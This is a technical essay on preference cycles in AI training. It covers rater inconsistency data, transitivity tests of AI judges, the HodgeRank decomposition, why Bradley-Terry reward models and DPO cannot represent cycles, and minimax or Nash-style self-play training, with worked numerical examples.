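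The proof assumes that each rater independently ranks the responses without ties or cycles. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. A more general version uses the Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better or worse than the others. Real responses often break that condition. If all the raters agree that one of three responses is the worst, those three can't form a cycle. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no figure for a prompt with, say, four responses.

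It is most relevant to the trained system, which chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, many of them about equally good. The people who produced a dataset with two responses per prompt probably have cyclic preferences, even though the dataset itself can't contain a cycle.

### Evidence from training data

The available measurements of human ratings mostly concern noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts. When the same rater had scored two very similar items, they counted a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent.

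In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms the figure was 240 of 673 (35.7 percent), but that probably overstates the noise. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps were justified. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, about 29 percent of scores differed by more than 15 points.

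Although these inconsistencies are not themselves cycles, since each involves two scores for much the same item, they suggest that raters' answers on close comparisons will often be unstable, which is enough to produce cycles by chance. The noise does not necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

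Few studies have directly counted three-way cycles in human judgments of AI responses, mainly because most datasets never have a rater compare all three pairs in a set of three responses. A rater typically sees just two responses to a prompt, and sees them only once. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice.

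Even a large dataset can't reveal cycles in human judgments if the way it was built rules them out. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but it reports cycle rates only for AI judges. Nearly all of the human preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Preferences derived from scores this way can't form a cycle, whatever the voters think. Nor can a single rater's preferences form a cycle when the rater ranks several responses at once and developers split the ranking into pairs.

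### AI judges

AI judges are easier to check for cycles because having them compare every pair costs little. Jahan and colleagues asked three models which of two long answers was better, repeated each question three times, and took the majority verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI responses.

| AI judge | Material | Violations of transitivity |
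|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |

All five are older models. The two studies also count cycles differently. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, since the third can't then complete a cycle. Leaving those triples out raises the rate. A judge that tossed a coin would produce cycles in 25 percent of all triples, but in 33 percent of the testable ones. Tripathi and colleagues count every case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, so their count could include ties between A and C.

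Some of these violations may come from the format. A judge that always picks the first answer will pick A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", which forms a cycle even if the judge has no preference among the answers. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order for this reason. They also found that when two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons, although they gave the two responses identical scores at least 85 percent of the time when scoring them separately. Picking a winner between equally good responses is a likely source of accidental cycles.

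A low violation rate also doesn't show that a judge has good judgment. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. GPT-4o had the lowest rate in the table, but it agreed with the human preference only 69 percent of the time. In the 419 cases where it disagreed, it chose the longer answer 248 times.

### Collecting judgments that can show a cycle

Developers who want to know whether their raters' preferences are cyclic need to collect data for the purpose. A modest sample is enough:

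1. Choose prompts at random, with three responses to each, and have every rater compare all three pairs.
2. Repeat the comparisons on two later days, mixing in other prompts so that raters don't remember their answers.
3. Swap the order of the two responses between rounds, and allow ties.
4. Record who gave each answer and in which round.

With 200 prompts, ten raters and three rounds, this takes 18,000 comparisons. Three rounds rule out most guessing, because a rater who guesses at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of giving the same cycle in all three. If everyone guessed, about eight of the 2,000 combinations of rater and prompt would still pass by luck.

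| Pattern in the answers | Likely source |
|---|---|
| A rater gives the same cycle in every round | The rater's own preferences |
| Each rater is consistent, but the majority is cyclic | Adding up different rankings |
| A rater is consistent within each round but changes ranking between rounds | Shifting standards |
| A rater's cycle disappears when repeated | Guessing |
| A rater's cycle reverses when the order is swapped | A habit of picking the first or second response |

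For more than three responses, it is still enough to check triples if raters have compared every pair and no pair is tied. Liu and colleagues show that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. The number of cyclic triples can mislead, though, because one careless answer could make a rater look very inconsistent. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of 102 options in a perfect order, except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cyclic triple if the two options are two places apart in the order, and 100 if they are at opposite ends.

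### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A better measure accounts for the strength of each preference. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which splits a set of preference strengths into a part that a single ranking can explain and a cyclic part. *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) had already used the same split, borrowed from the analysis of electrical circuits, to study elections.

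Jiang and colleagues explain the idea with exchange rates. Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 0.90 pounds and a pound buys 1.30 dollars. Changing a dollar into euros, then pounds, then back into dollars gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 1.30 = 1.053 dollars, a profit of about 5 percent. Traders call this triangular arbitrage. It is impossible only if the three rates multiply to 1, in which case each currency has a single value that explains all the rates. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the logarithms of the three rates must add up to zero. This is the same cycle sum, except that exchange rates are prices, so a non-zero sum means real profit is available.

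With three responses, the cyclic part on every pair is a third of the cycle sum. The ten raters' cycle sum is 2.10, so the cyclic part is 0.70. The rest of the value on each pair is the ranking part.

| Pair | Preference strength | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Sum of squares | 1.60 | 0.13 | 1.47 |

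The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.15 for B, 0 for C and −0.15 for A. The differences between these scores fit the observed strengths with the least squared error. The squares of the ranking and cyclic parts add up to the total, so the cyclic part accounts for 1.47 of 1.60, or about 92 percent. A ranking based on these scores would explain only the other 8 percent or so, and it would put B above A even though A beats B by 6 to 4.

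With three responses, a cyclic share below one third rules out a preference cycle, and a share above two thirds guarantees one. Between those values, developers have to check the directions of the three preferences. A share above zero doesn't prove there is a cycle, since the share is 27 percent in the earlier example of choices that were inconsistent but not cyclic (80, 80 and 70 percent).

Noise also adds to the cyclic share, and adds more when there are more responses. If the strengths were pure noise of equal size on every pair, the average share for *n* responses would be (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 33 percent for three responses and 80 percent for ten. A high share among ten responses may therefore mean only that the raters had no clear preferences. Even with three responses, a small sample of raters can produce a cycle by chance. If the ten raters were a random sample from a larger population,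 and their answers to different pairs were independent, the cycle sum of 2.10 would have a standard error of about 1.2. With 100 raters and the same splits, the standard error would be about 0.4, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A common fix for unanimous votes, whose log-odds are infinite, is to add half a vote to each side.

When some pairs haven't been compared, checking triangles can miss a cycle. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options where every triangle that can be checked adds up to zero, but a loop through all six does not. This can't happen if raters have compared every pair. When the data are complete, the split can also show where the cycles are. People's combined judgments might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.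 A ranking would then be reliable between the groups but not within them.

The pooled figures can't show whether a cycle comes from individual raters or from combining their answers, so developers should also run the split on each rater's answers. One rater's answers don't give usable log-odds, but each choice can be scored as +1 or −1 instead. A rater with a consistent ranking then has a cyclic share of 11 percent, and a rater with a cycle has 100 percent. Each of the ten raters scores 11 percent, but averaging their answers gives the margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which have a cyclic share of 93 percent. None of the ten raters made a mistake, so correcting individual labels would not remove this cycle.

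## What reward models and pairwise preference models do with a cycle

If developers train a reward model on the ten raters' answers without removing the cycle, the model learns a compromise ranking because it cannot represent a cycle. A pairwise preference model trained on the same answers can reproduce the cycle exactly.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response X has a score r(X), and the formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

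P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

The modeled probability that a rater prefers X to Y is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. The preference strength of X over Y is r(X) − r(Y), so the preference strengths around a cycle always sum to zero. Developers fit the scores by finding the values that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

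If the raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.134 for B, 0 for C and −0.134 for A. Only the differences between scores matter, so setting C to zero is a convention.

| Pair | Raters | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 43% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| C over A | 70% | 53% |

The cycle is gone, and the model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although six out of ten prefer A. Adding more raters with the same splits would not change the scores. The fit is also very poor. Compared with predicting 50-50 for every pair, the best scores reduce the training loss by only about 7 percent as much as predicting the true splits would.

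Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that a non-zero cycle sum always leaves some misfit, with a lower bound that grows with the square of the cycle sum. They also show that the problem can be worse for a reward model that makes finer distinctions. A model that represents A and C identically has to give them the same score, which removes the cycle but also loses the real difference between them. Representing them separately recovers that difference but brings back the cycle. In their experiments on synthetic data and three public preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

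### Average wins decide the order

B gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate. It wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and 70 percent of those with C, an average of 55 percent. C averages 50 percent and A 45 percent. At the best fit, the model's predicted average for each response must equal the observed average, since otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. A response with a higher average therefore always gets a higher score.

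Voting theorists call this ranking by average wins the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove the result for a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each response. Real reward models have neither, and they describe cases in which a restricted model ranks two responses in the opposite order from every rater.

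The Borda count can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red-green-blue and three people rank them blue-red-green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

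Developers sometimes replace the split of votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the running example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three scores are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that in a tie like this, randomness in training will probably give one response a slightly higher score for reasons unrelated to the raters.

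A slight lead can matter a lot once developers train the policy. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal result is

π(X) ∝ π₀(X) · e^(r(X)/β)

where π(X) is the probability that the trained policy outputs X, π₀(X) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the starting model outputs A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy outputs B 75 percent of the time, C 20 percent and A 5 percent. A lead of 0.134, which stood for a 53-47 split, has become a ratio of almost four to one.

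### Whoever chooses the comparisons chooses the winner

The averages depend on which other responses each response was compared with. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between the predicted and true preference splits, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If one set of scores can match every split, the weights make no difference given enough data. When there is a cycle, no set of scores can match every split, so the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

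Pásztor and colleagues showed that leaving out one pair changes the winner. The table gives the fitted scores for the ten raters when one pair is left out, and in two cases where the developers collect all three pairs but more comparisons for some pairs than others.

| Comparisons collected | A | B | C | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | B |
| A-B three times as often as the others | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | A |
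| B-C half as often as the others | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | C |
| No C-A comparisons | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0 | A |
| No A-B comparisons | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | B |
| No B-C comparisons | −0.85 | −1.25 | 0 | C |

Modest changes in how often each pair appears can change the winner. A ranks first if the A-B pair appears more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, and C ranks first if the B-C pair appears less than three-quarters as often as each of the others. A developer can create such imbalances unintentionally by drawing pairs from a model's own outputs, because the responses the model produces most often will also be compared most often.

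The last three rows are the most misleading because they look the most certain. Without any C-A comparisons, the model predicts that 78 percent of raters prefer A to C, when only 30 percent do. Two pairs can't form a cycle, so the model fits the comparisons it was given perfectly, and checking its accuracy on those pairs wouldn't reveal the error.

Adding responses can change the ranking, just as choosing pairs can. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of A that raters find exactly as good as A, and the raters again compare all pairs equally often. C now averages 57 percent, B 50 percent and A 47 percent, so C takes first place from B because the response that C beats now appears twice. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies are common among responses sampled from a language model. They describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but developers then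 have to decide how to measure similarity.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a dataset will always fit the Bradley-Terry formula, whatever people prefer, when the winning and losing responses to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is to come from the winning source than the losing one. A good fit on such data is therefore no evidence that human preferences are free of cycles.

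### Direct preference optimization keeps the single score

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known way of doing this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the formula for the ideal policy above. Solving that formula for the score gives

r(X) = β · ln(π(X)/π₀(X)) + a constant

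The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, it cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the scores with the policy's own probabilities. If W is the response that the rater chose and L is the one that the rater rejected, the training loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( β · ln(π(W)/π₀(W)) − β · ln(π(L)/π₀(L)) )

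where σ is the logistic function. Training raises the probability of W relative to the starting model and lowers that of L, with the largest changes where the policy currently has the two in the wrong order.

DPO has no separate reward model, but each response X still has a single score, β · ln(π(X)/π₀(X)), because the trained model π and the starting model π₀ each give it one probability. The differences between three such scores therefore add up to zero around a cycle, as before. If the starting model outputs A, B and C equally often, β is 0.1 and the raters compare all pairs equally often, then perfectly optimized DPO gives the same policy as the reward model did: B 75 percent, C 20 percent and A 5 percent. Changing which pairs the raters compare also has the same effect as it did with the reward model.

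*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) separates two approximations in standard training: turning comparisons into one score per response, and trusting a reward model on responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes only the second. Several of its relatives, including identity preference optimization (IPO), replace the logistic loss with another function of the same difference between two scores, so they can't represent a cycle either. Dong and colleagues extend their lower bound on the misfit to DPO.

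### Models that can keep the cycle

Pairwise preference models that read both responses together can learn the ten raters' splits, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two practical drawbacks. The prediction can change when the two responses swap places, and the computation needed rises quickly with the number of responses. For ten responses, a reward model computes 10 scores, while a pairwise model has 45 pairs to compare.

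Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model avoids both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers, a vector v, instead of a single score. The preference strength of X over Y is

s(X over Y) = ⟨R v(X), v(Y)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. R is a fixed matrix that treats each pair of entries in a vector as a point on a plane and rotates it by 90 degrees. Swapping X and Y therefore reverses the sign of the result but not its size, so the preference can't depend on which is presented first.

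If a model gives each response two numbers, each response is a point in a plane. When all the points are the same distance from the centre, they lie on a circle, and the strength of the preference for X over Y is a constant times the sine of the angle from X round to Y. A response beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. Placing A at 0 degrees, B at 152 and C at 256, with a constant of 0.873, reproduces all three of the raters' splits exactly.

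The Bradley-Terry formula is the special case in which the second number is the same for every response. Zhang and colleagues also prove that longer vectors can represent any set of preference strengths among a fixed number of responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on the same vectors.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four cyclic datasets, which they built from ratings of AI responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100 percent of the preferences correctly in each dataset, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50 and 63 percent. A single ranking can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so the best Bradley-Terry score was close to the maximum of 67 percent. The test also used new pairs from the training dataset, so it shows that the General Preference Model can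 store a cycle but not how well it would find one in other data.

The wheel can't represent a fourth response, D, that beats A, B and C. D beats only responses within the half-turn ahead of it, and three responses that form a cycle never fit inside half a turn, so at least one of them ties with D or beats it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors help, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the vectors can't also represent a response that beats every member.

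Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

s(X over Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + ⟨v(X), W v(Y)⟩

The last term works like the General Preference Model, with a matrix W that also flips the sign when X and Y swap. D can now win if its score is high enough, however complicated the cycle below it is. This is a trainable version of HodgeRank's split into a ranking part and a cyclic part.

The split between the ranking and the cyclic term is unique only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore include some of the ranking. This makes the term's size an unreliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

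Huang and colleagues compared the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most tasks involve picking the best of four responses. The table shows the average accuracy of the best version of each.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model gains 1.23 percentage points over the better alternative on Gemma and 0.85 points on Llama. I would not make much of either gain, because minor design choices change accuracy by about as much. When Huang and colleagues stopped forcing the vectors to have length 1, one version of the Llama model rose from 70.67 to 71.25 percent, above the best result in the table. The benchmark is also a poor test for cycles, because a single score can represent which of four responses is the right answer.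 The gains may therefore come from a more flexible model rather than from cycles in human preferences.

A model that keeps the cycle gives developers no single score to maximise, so they usually combine it with self-play training, in which the policy competes against versions of itself.

### A single score does not stop the losses

A reward model's scores have no cycle, so they can limit how much an agent that follows them loses to a money pump, but only if the agent reliably refuses swaps that cost more than they are worth to it. Language models don't choose that reliably. Chawla and colleagues note that these models frequently refuse to choose between two options, especially in hard ethical cases, and may then state that they are picking at random.

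Suppose a trader charges 10 cents per swap, and the agent accepts each offer with a probability given by the logistic function of its preference strength minus the price, still counting one unit of log-odds as a dollar. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and repeats any offer the agent refuses.

An agent with the ten raters' cyclic preferences accepts each of the first two swaps with probability σ(0.85 − 0.10), or 68 percent, and the third with probability σ(0.41 − 0.10), or 58 percent. The agent loses 30 cents each time it completes the circuit, which takes an average of 1/0.68 + 1/0.68 + 1/0.58 = 4.7 offers.

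An agent that uses the reward model's scores instead gains 0.134 by moving from A to C or from C to B, so it accepts each of those trades with probability σ(0.134 − 0.10), or 51 percent. Moving from B back to A lowers its score by 0.268 and costs another 10 cents, but it still accepts 41 percent of the time. It loses 30 cents every 6.4 offers. Removing the cycle has slowed the losses by about a quarter, but an agent indifferent between A, B and C would lose money at about the same rate, 30 cents every 6.3 offers.

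Making the choices less random has a much bigger effect. In the middle column below, the log-odds of accepting each offer are multiplied by ten. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.1 would do the same to a yes-or-no answer.

| Average offers per 30 cents lost | Choices as above | Ten times sharper | Always takes the better side |
|---|---|---|---|
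| Cyclic preferences | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Single score per item | 6.4 | 44 | Never completes the circuit |

An agent that gives each item a single score and always takes the better side of each offer pays 10 cents for C and 10 cents for B, then refuses to go back to A. It has spent 20 cents on something worth about 27 cents more to it than A. The agent with cyclic preferences loses money faster as its choices become more consistent, because it turns down fewer offers by accident. Lowering the temperature therefore protects an agent only if its preference strengths are free of cycles. If they are not, it makes the agent lose money faster.

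### The finished agent can still have cyclic preferences

All of this assumes that the agent's choices follow the scores, which training doesn't guarantee. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with desirable properties need not produce a policy that shares them. One reason is that the starting model influences the policy. Suppose the starting model outputs A, the response with the lowest score, 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each. After ideal training on the reward model's scores with β at 0.1, the policy still outputs A most often, at 49 percent, compared with 40 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

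Real training falls short of even that ideal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often models trained on preferences gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For most of the leading models at the time, the figure was below 60 percent on common datasets, well below what perfect training would have achieved. The paper attributes this to the DPO objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. These are old models, but the experiment shows that a model can fail to learn the ranking its training objective implies.

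Even perfect training can produce an agent with cyclic preferences, because a reward model's scores on one prompt don't constrain its scores on another. Suppose the training data includes three prompts that ask the agent to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, and the ten raters judge the answers. Each prompt has only two answers, so the reward model can match the raters' splits exactly on all three. It scores "A" 0.41 higher than "B" on the first prompt, "B" 0.85 higher than "C" on the second, and "C" 0.85 higher than "A" on the third.

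Training then turns a modest disagreement among ten consistent people into a nearly certain cycle in one agent. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained agent chooses A over B 98 percent of the time, and B over C and C over A more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the 10-cent price didn't change the agent's answers, a trader could lead it through the whole cycle in little more than three offers on average.

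Most training data probably contains few prompts like these. If so, the agent's trading choices depend on how it generalises from other data. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent choices in all seven models they tested, and they suggest that training itself could be a source of the inconsistency. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the pooled feedback of many annotators, who may each apply different values to the same comparison.

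## What minimax training aims at

A pairwise preference model can reproduce the ten raters' cycle, but it gives developers no best response to train towards, because for every response there is another that most raters would prefer. Minimax training therefore aims at the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is usually a random mixture of responses.

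The definition comes from a game between a policy and a rival policy, each chosen without knowledge of the other. Both produce a response, and the policy's payoff is the margin, the share of raters who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the rival's. The rival's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. These are the margins for the ten raters:

| Policy's response | Rival gives A | Rival gives B | Rival gives C |
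|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

If either policy randomizes its responses, the payoff is the average margin. A minimax winner is a policy whose payoff against its most damaging rival is as high as possible. That payoff can't be above zero, because a rival can always copy the policy and tie.

Some policy always reaches zero, meaning that it loses to no rival. If every policy lost to some rival, then by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, a single mixture of rivals would beat every policy. But a policy could copy that mixture and tie with it, so no such mixture exists.

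### Solving the running example

With three responses in a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 0.4 (the margin of B over C), B gets 0.4 (C over A) and C gets 0.2 (A over B). These happen to add up to 1, so the minimax winner gives A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 20 percent. Each response wins exactly half of its comparisons with this mixture:

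- A wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%
- B wins 0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%
- C wins 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%

Since every response ties with the minimax winner, so does every mixture of responses. The reward model ranked A last, but the minimax winner uses A as often as B. A is the only response that beats B. A policy that always gave B, the reward model's favourite, would lose to A by 6 to 4.

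For more than three responses, linear programming can find the mixture efficiently. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the minimax winner is unique when an odd number of raters each give a strict ranking, and almost always unique otherwise. If one response beats all the others, the minimax winner gives it every time.

Some versions of minimax training count only which response won each pair, not by how much. Every margin in the cycle then becomes 1, and the solution is to choose each of the three responses a third of the time. Under the raters' real splits, B would beat that mixture 53 percent of the time, so developers who replace votes with majority verdicts before training are aiming at a different policy from the one the real splits would give.

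### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Voting theorists now call the solutions maximal lotteries. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea several times. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to machine learning as the *von Neumann winner*, for systems that learn from comparisons between pairs of actions.

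*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) applied it to language models. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The method fits a pairwise preference model and then uses it to train the policy. The main algorithm, Nash-MD, draws one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current policy and the starting model, and uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that this approach and its variants aim at the maximal lottery.

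Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture is also more stable. In their example, three equally large groups of people produce a symmetrical cycle, and the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. If one group shrinks by 3 percentage points and the others grow by 1.5 each, the shares become 34.8, 34.8 and 30.3 percent. After that change, a policy that maximises a reward model's score always gives one response, and it would always give a different one if that group had grown slightly instead.

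### Self-play preference optimization

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a single policy against itself. For a language model, each round would work like this:

1. Sample several trajectories from the current policy for the same prompt. A trajectory is one complete attempt, such as a full response or a robot's whole sequence of movements.
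2. Compare them in pairs, using a preference model, an AI judge or people.
3. Reward each trajectory with the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that trajectories with high rewards become more likely, and start again.

The reward for a response depends on what else the policy currently produces. If the policy gives A, B and C equally often, B wins 53 percent of its comparisons, C 50 percent and A 47 percent, so the first update favours B, as a reward model would. If B's share then grows to 80 percent, with A and C at 10 percent each, A wins 56 percent, B 51 percent and C 36 percent, so the next update favours A, whereas a reward model with fixed scores would still favour B.

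The game has two players, but training needs only one policy, because two identical copies would face the same problem, make the same updates and stay identical.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this procedure works if the update rule has "no regret". That means its average reward over time approaches what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. After *T* rounds, the average of all the policies so far is an approximate minimax winner, with an error of at most

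2 · Reg(*T*) / *T*

where Reg(*T*) is the total reward lost by not having used the best fixed policy throughout, and the error is twice the margin by which the best rival wins. For one standard update rule, choosing among *n* responses to a single prompt, the error is at most 8√(ln *n* / *T*). With three responses, about 7,000 rounds are enough to guarantee that no rival beats the average policy more than 52.5 percent of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

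Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a method that kept refitting a reward model during training. They used three options and three groups of simulated raters whose combined preferences were cyclic, varied the group sizes, and ran 50 million training steps each time. Self-play came very close to the exact minimax winner, while the reward-model method typically settled on a single option. The comparison is fair because they tuned the reward model's settings. They found that updating it less often made the policy settle on an arbitrary option too early, while updating it more often made training unstable.

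However, the self-play result is the average of the policy's choices over the whole of training, so it doesn't show that the final policy was a good mixture. The second experiment suggests that it may not be. It trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences under which each direction of travel loses to the directions slightly ahead of it. The ideal policy picks a direction at random. Instead, the robot's direction turned through full circles as training went on, so only the average over training matched the ideal.

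### The average policy and the last policy

Simple self-play can circle the solution without reaching it. With the ten raters' preferences, the update rule behind the 7,000-round figure moves the policy around the 40-40-20 mixture and slightly further from it with each step. The average of the policies still approaches the mixture if the steps are small. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each response. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls this prohibitive for large models. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm instead returns the single policy that did best on validation data, but their theorem doesn't cover that policy.

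Developers therefore want *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy itself gets close to the solution. The usual way to get it is to penalise both players for straying from the starting model. The solution then satisfies

π(X) ∝ π₀(X) · e^(w(X)/β)

where β is again the size of the penalty and w(X) is the probability that X beats a response drawn from π itself. This is the formula for the ideal policy under a reward model, with a win rate in place of the fixed score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty guarantees a single solution, known in game theory as a quantal response equilibrium.

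But that solution is no longer the minimax winner. The table shows the solution for the ten raters and how often the best rival beats it.

| Starting model (A, B, C) | β | A | B | C | Best rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No penalty | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 38.6% | 41.3% | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Equal shares | 0.1 | 30.6% | 42.7% | 26.7% | 52.3% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.1 | 72.0% | 4.7% | 23.3% | 63.4% |

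In the last row, a rival that always gives C wins almost two thirds of the time, even though training reached its target exactly. Cutting β to 0.01 brings that policy back to roughly 39, 35 and 26 percent, and the best rival wins only 51 percent. So anyone relying on the minimax guarantee needs to know the size of the penalty and what the starting model was like.

Researchers have recently tried to get a good final policy with less distortion. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting trial policy, and uses them to update the original policy. They prove that the algorithm's final policy approaches the penalised solution exponentially fast. It can also approach the true minimax winner in a number of steps roughly proportional to one over the desired error.

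Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, omit the penalty. Their final policy approaches the true minimax winner exponentially fast after an initial period, provided that some minimax winner gives every possible response a positive probability. This condition holds for A, B and C. It would fail with a fourth response that everyone ranked last, and a language model can produce any number of such responses. They confirmed the result on artificial games with 10 options, and their method also beat the alternatives when a neural network chose among 100 options. They lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

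Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study neural network policies in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. For simple self-play, they could prove last-iterate convergence only when the penalty is large enough, and in their experiments with small penalties the policy sometimes got worse during training. Adding a second penalty, for moving too far from a recent version of the policy, removed that condition from the proof. They also used this method to train Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. An AI judge preferred its responses to those of two other methods in 53 and 56 percent of comparisons. This shows that the method is practical, but beating two rivals is a much weaker result than the guarantee, which covers every rival.

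Training also has to collect comparisons that reveal the policy's weaknesses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that training has to sample informative responses and also include opponents that expose the parts of the game the policy has learned badly.

### What the guarantee covers

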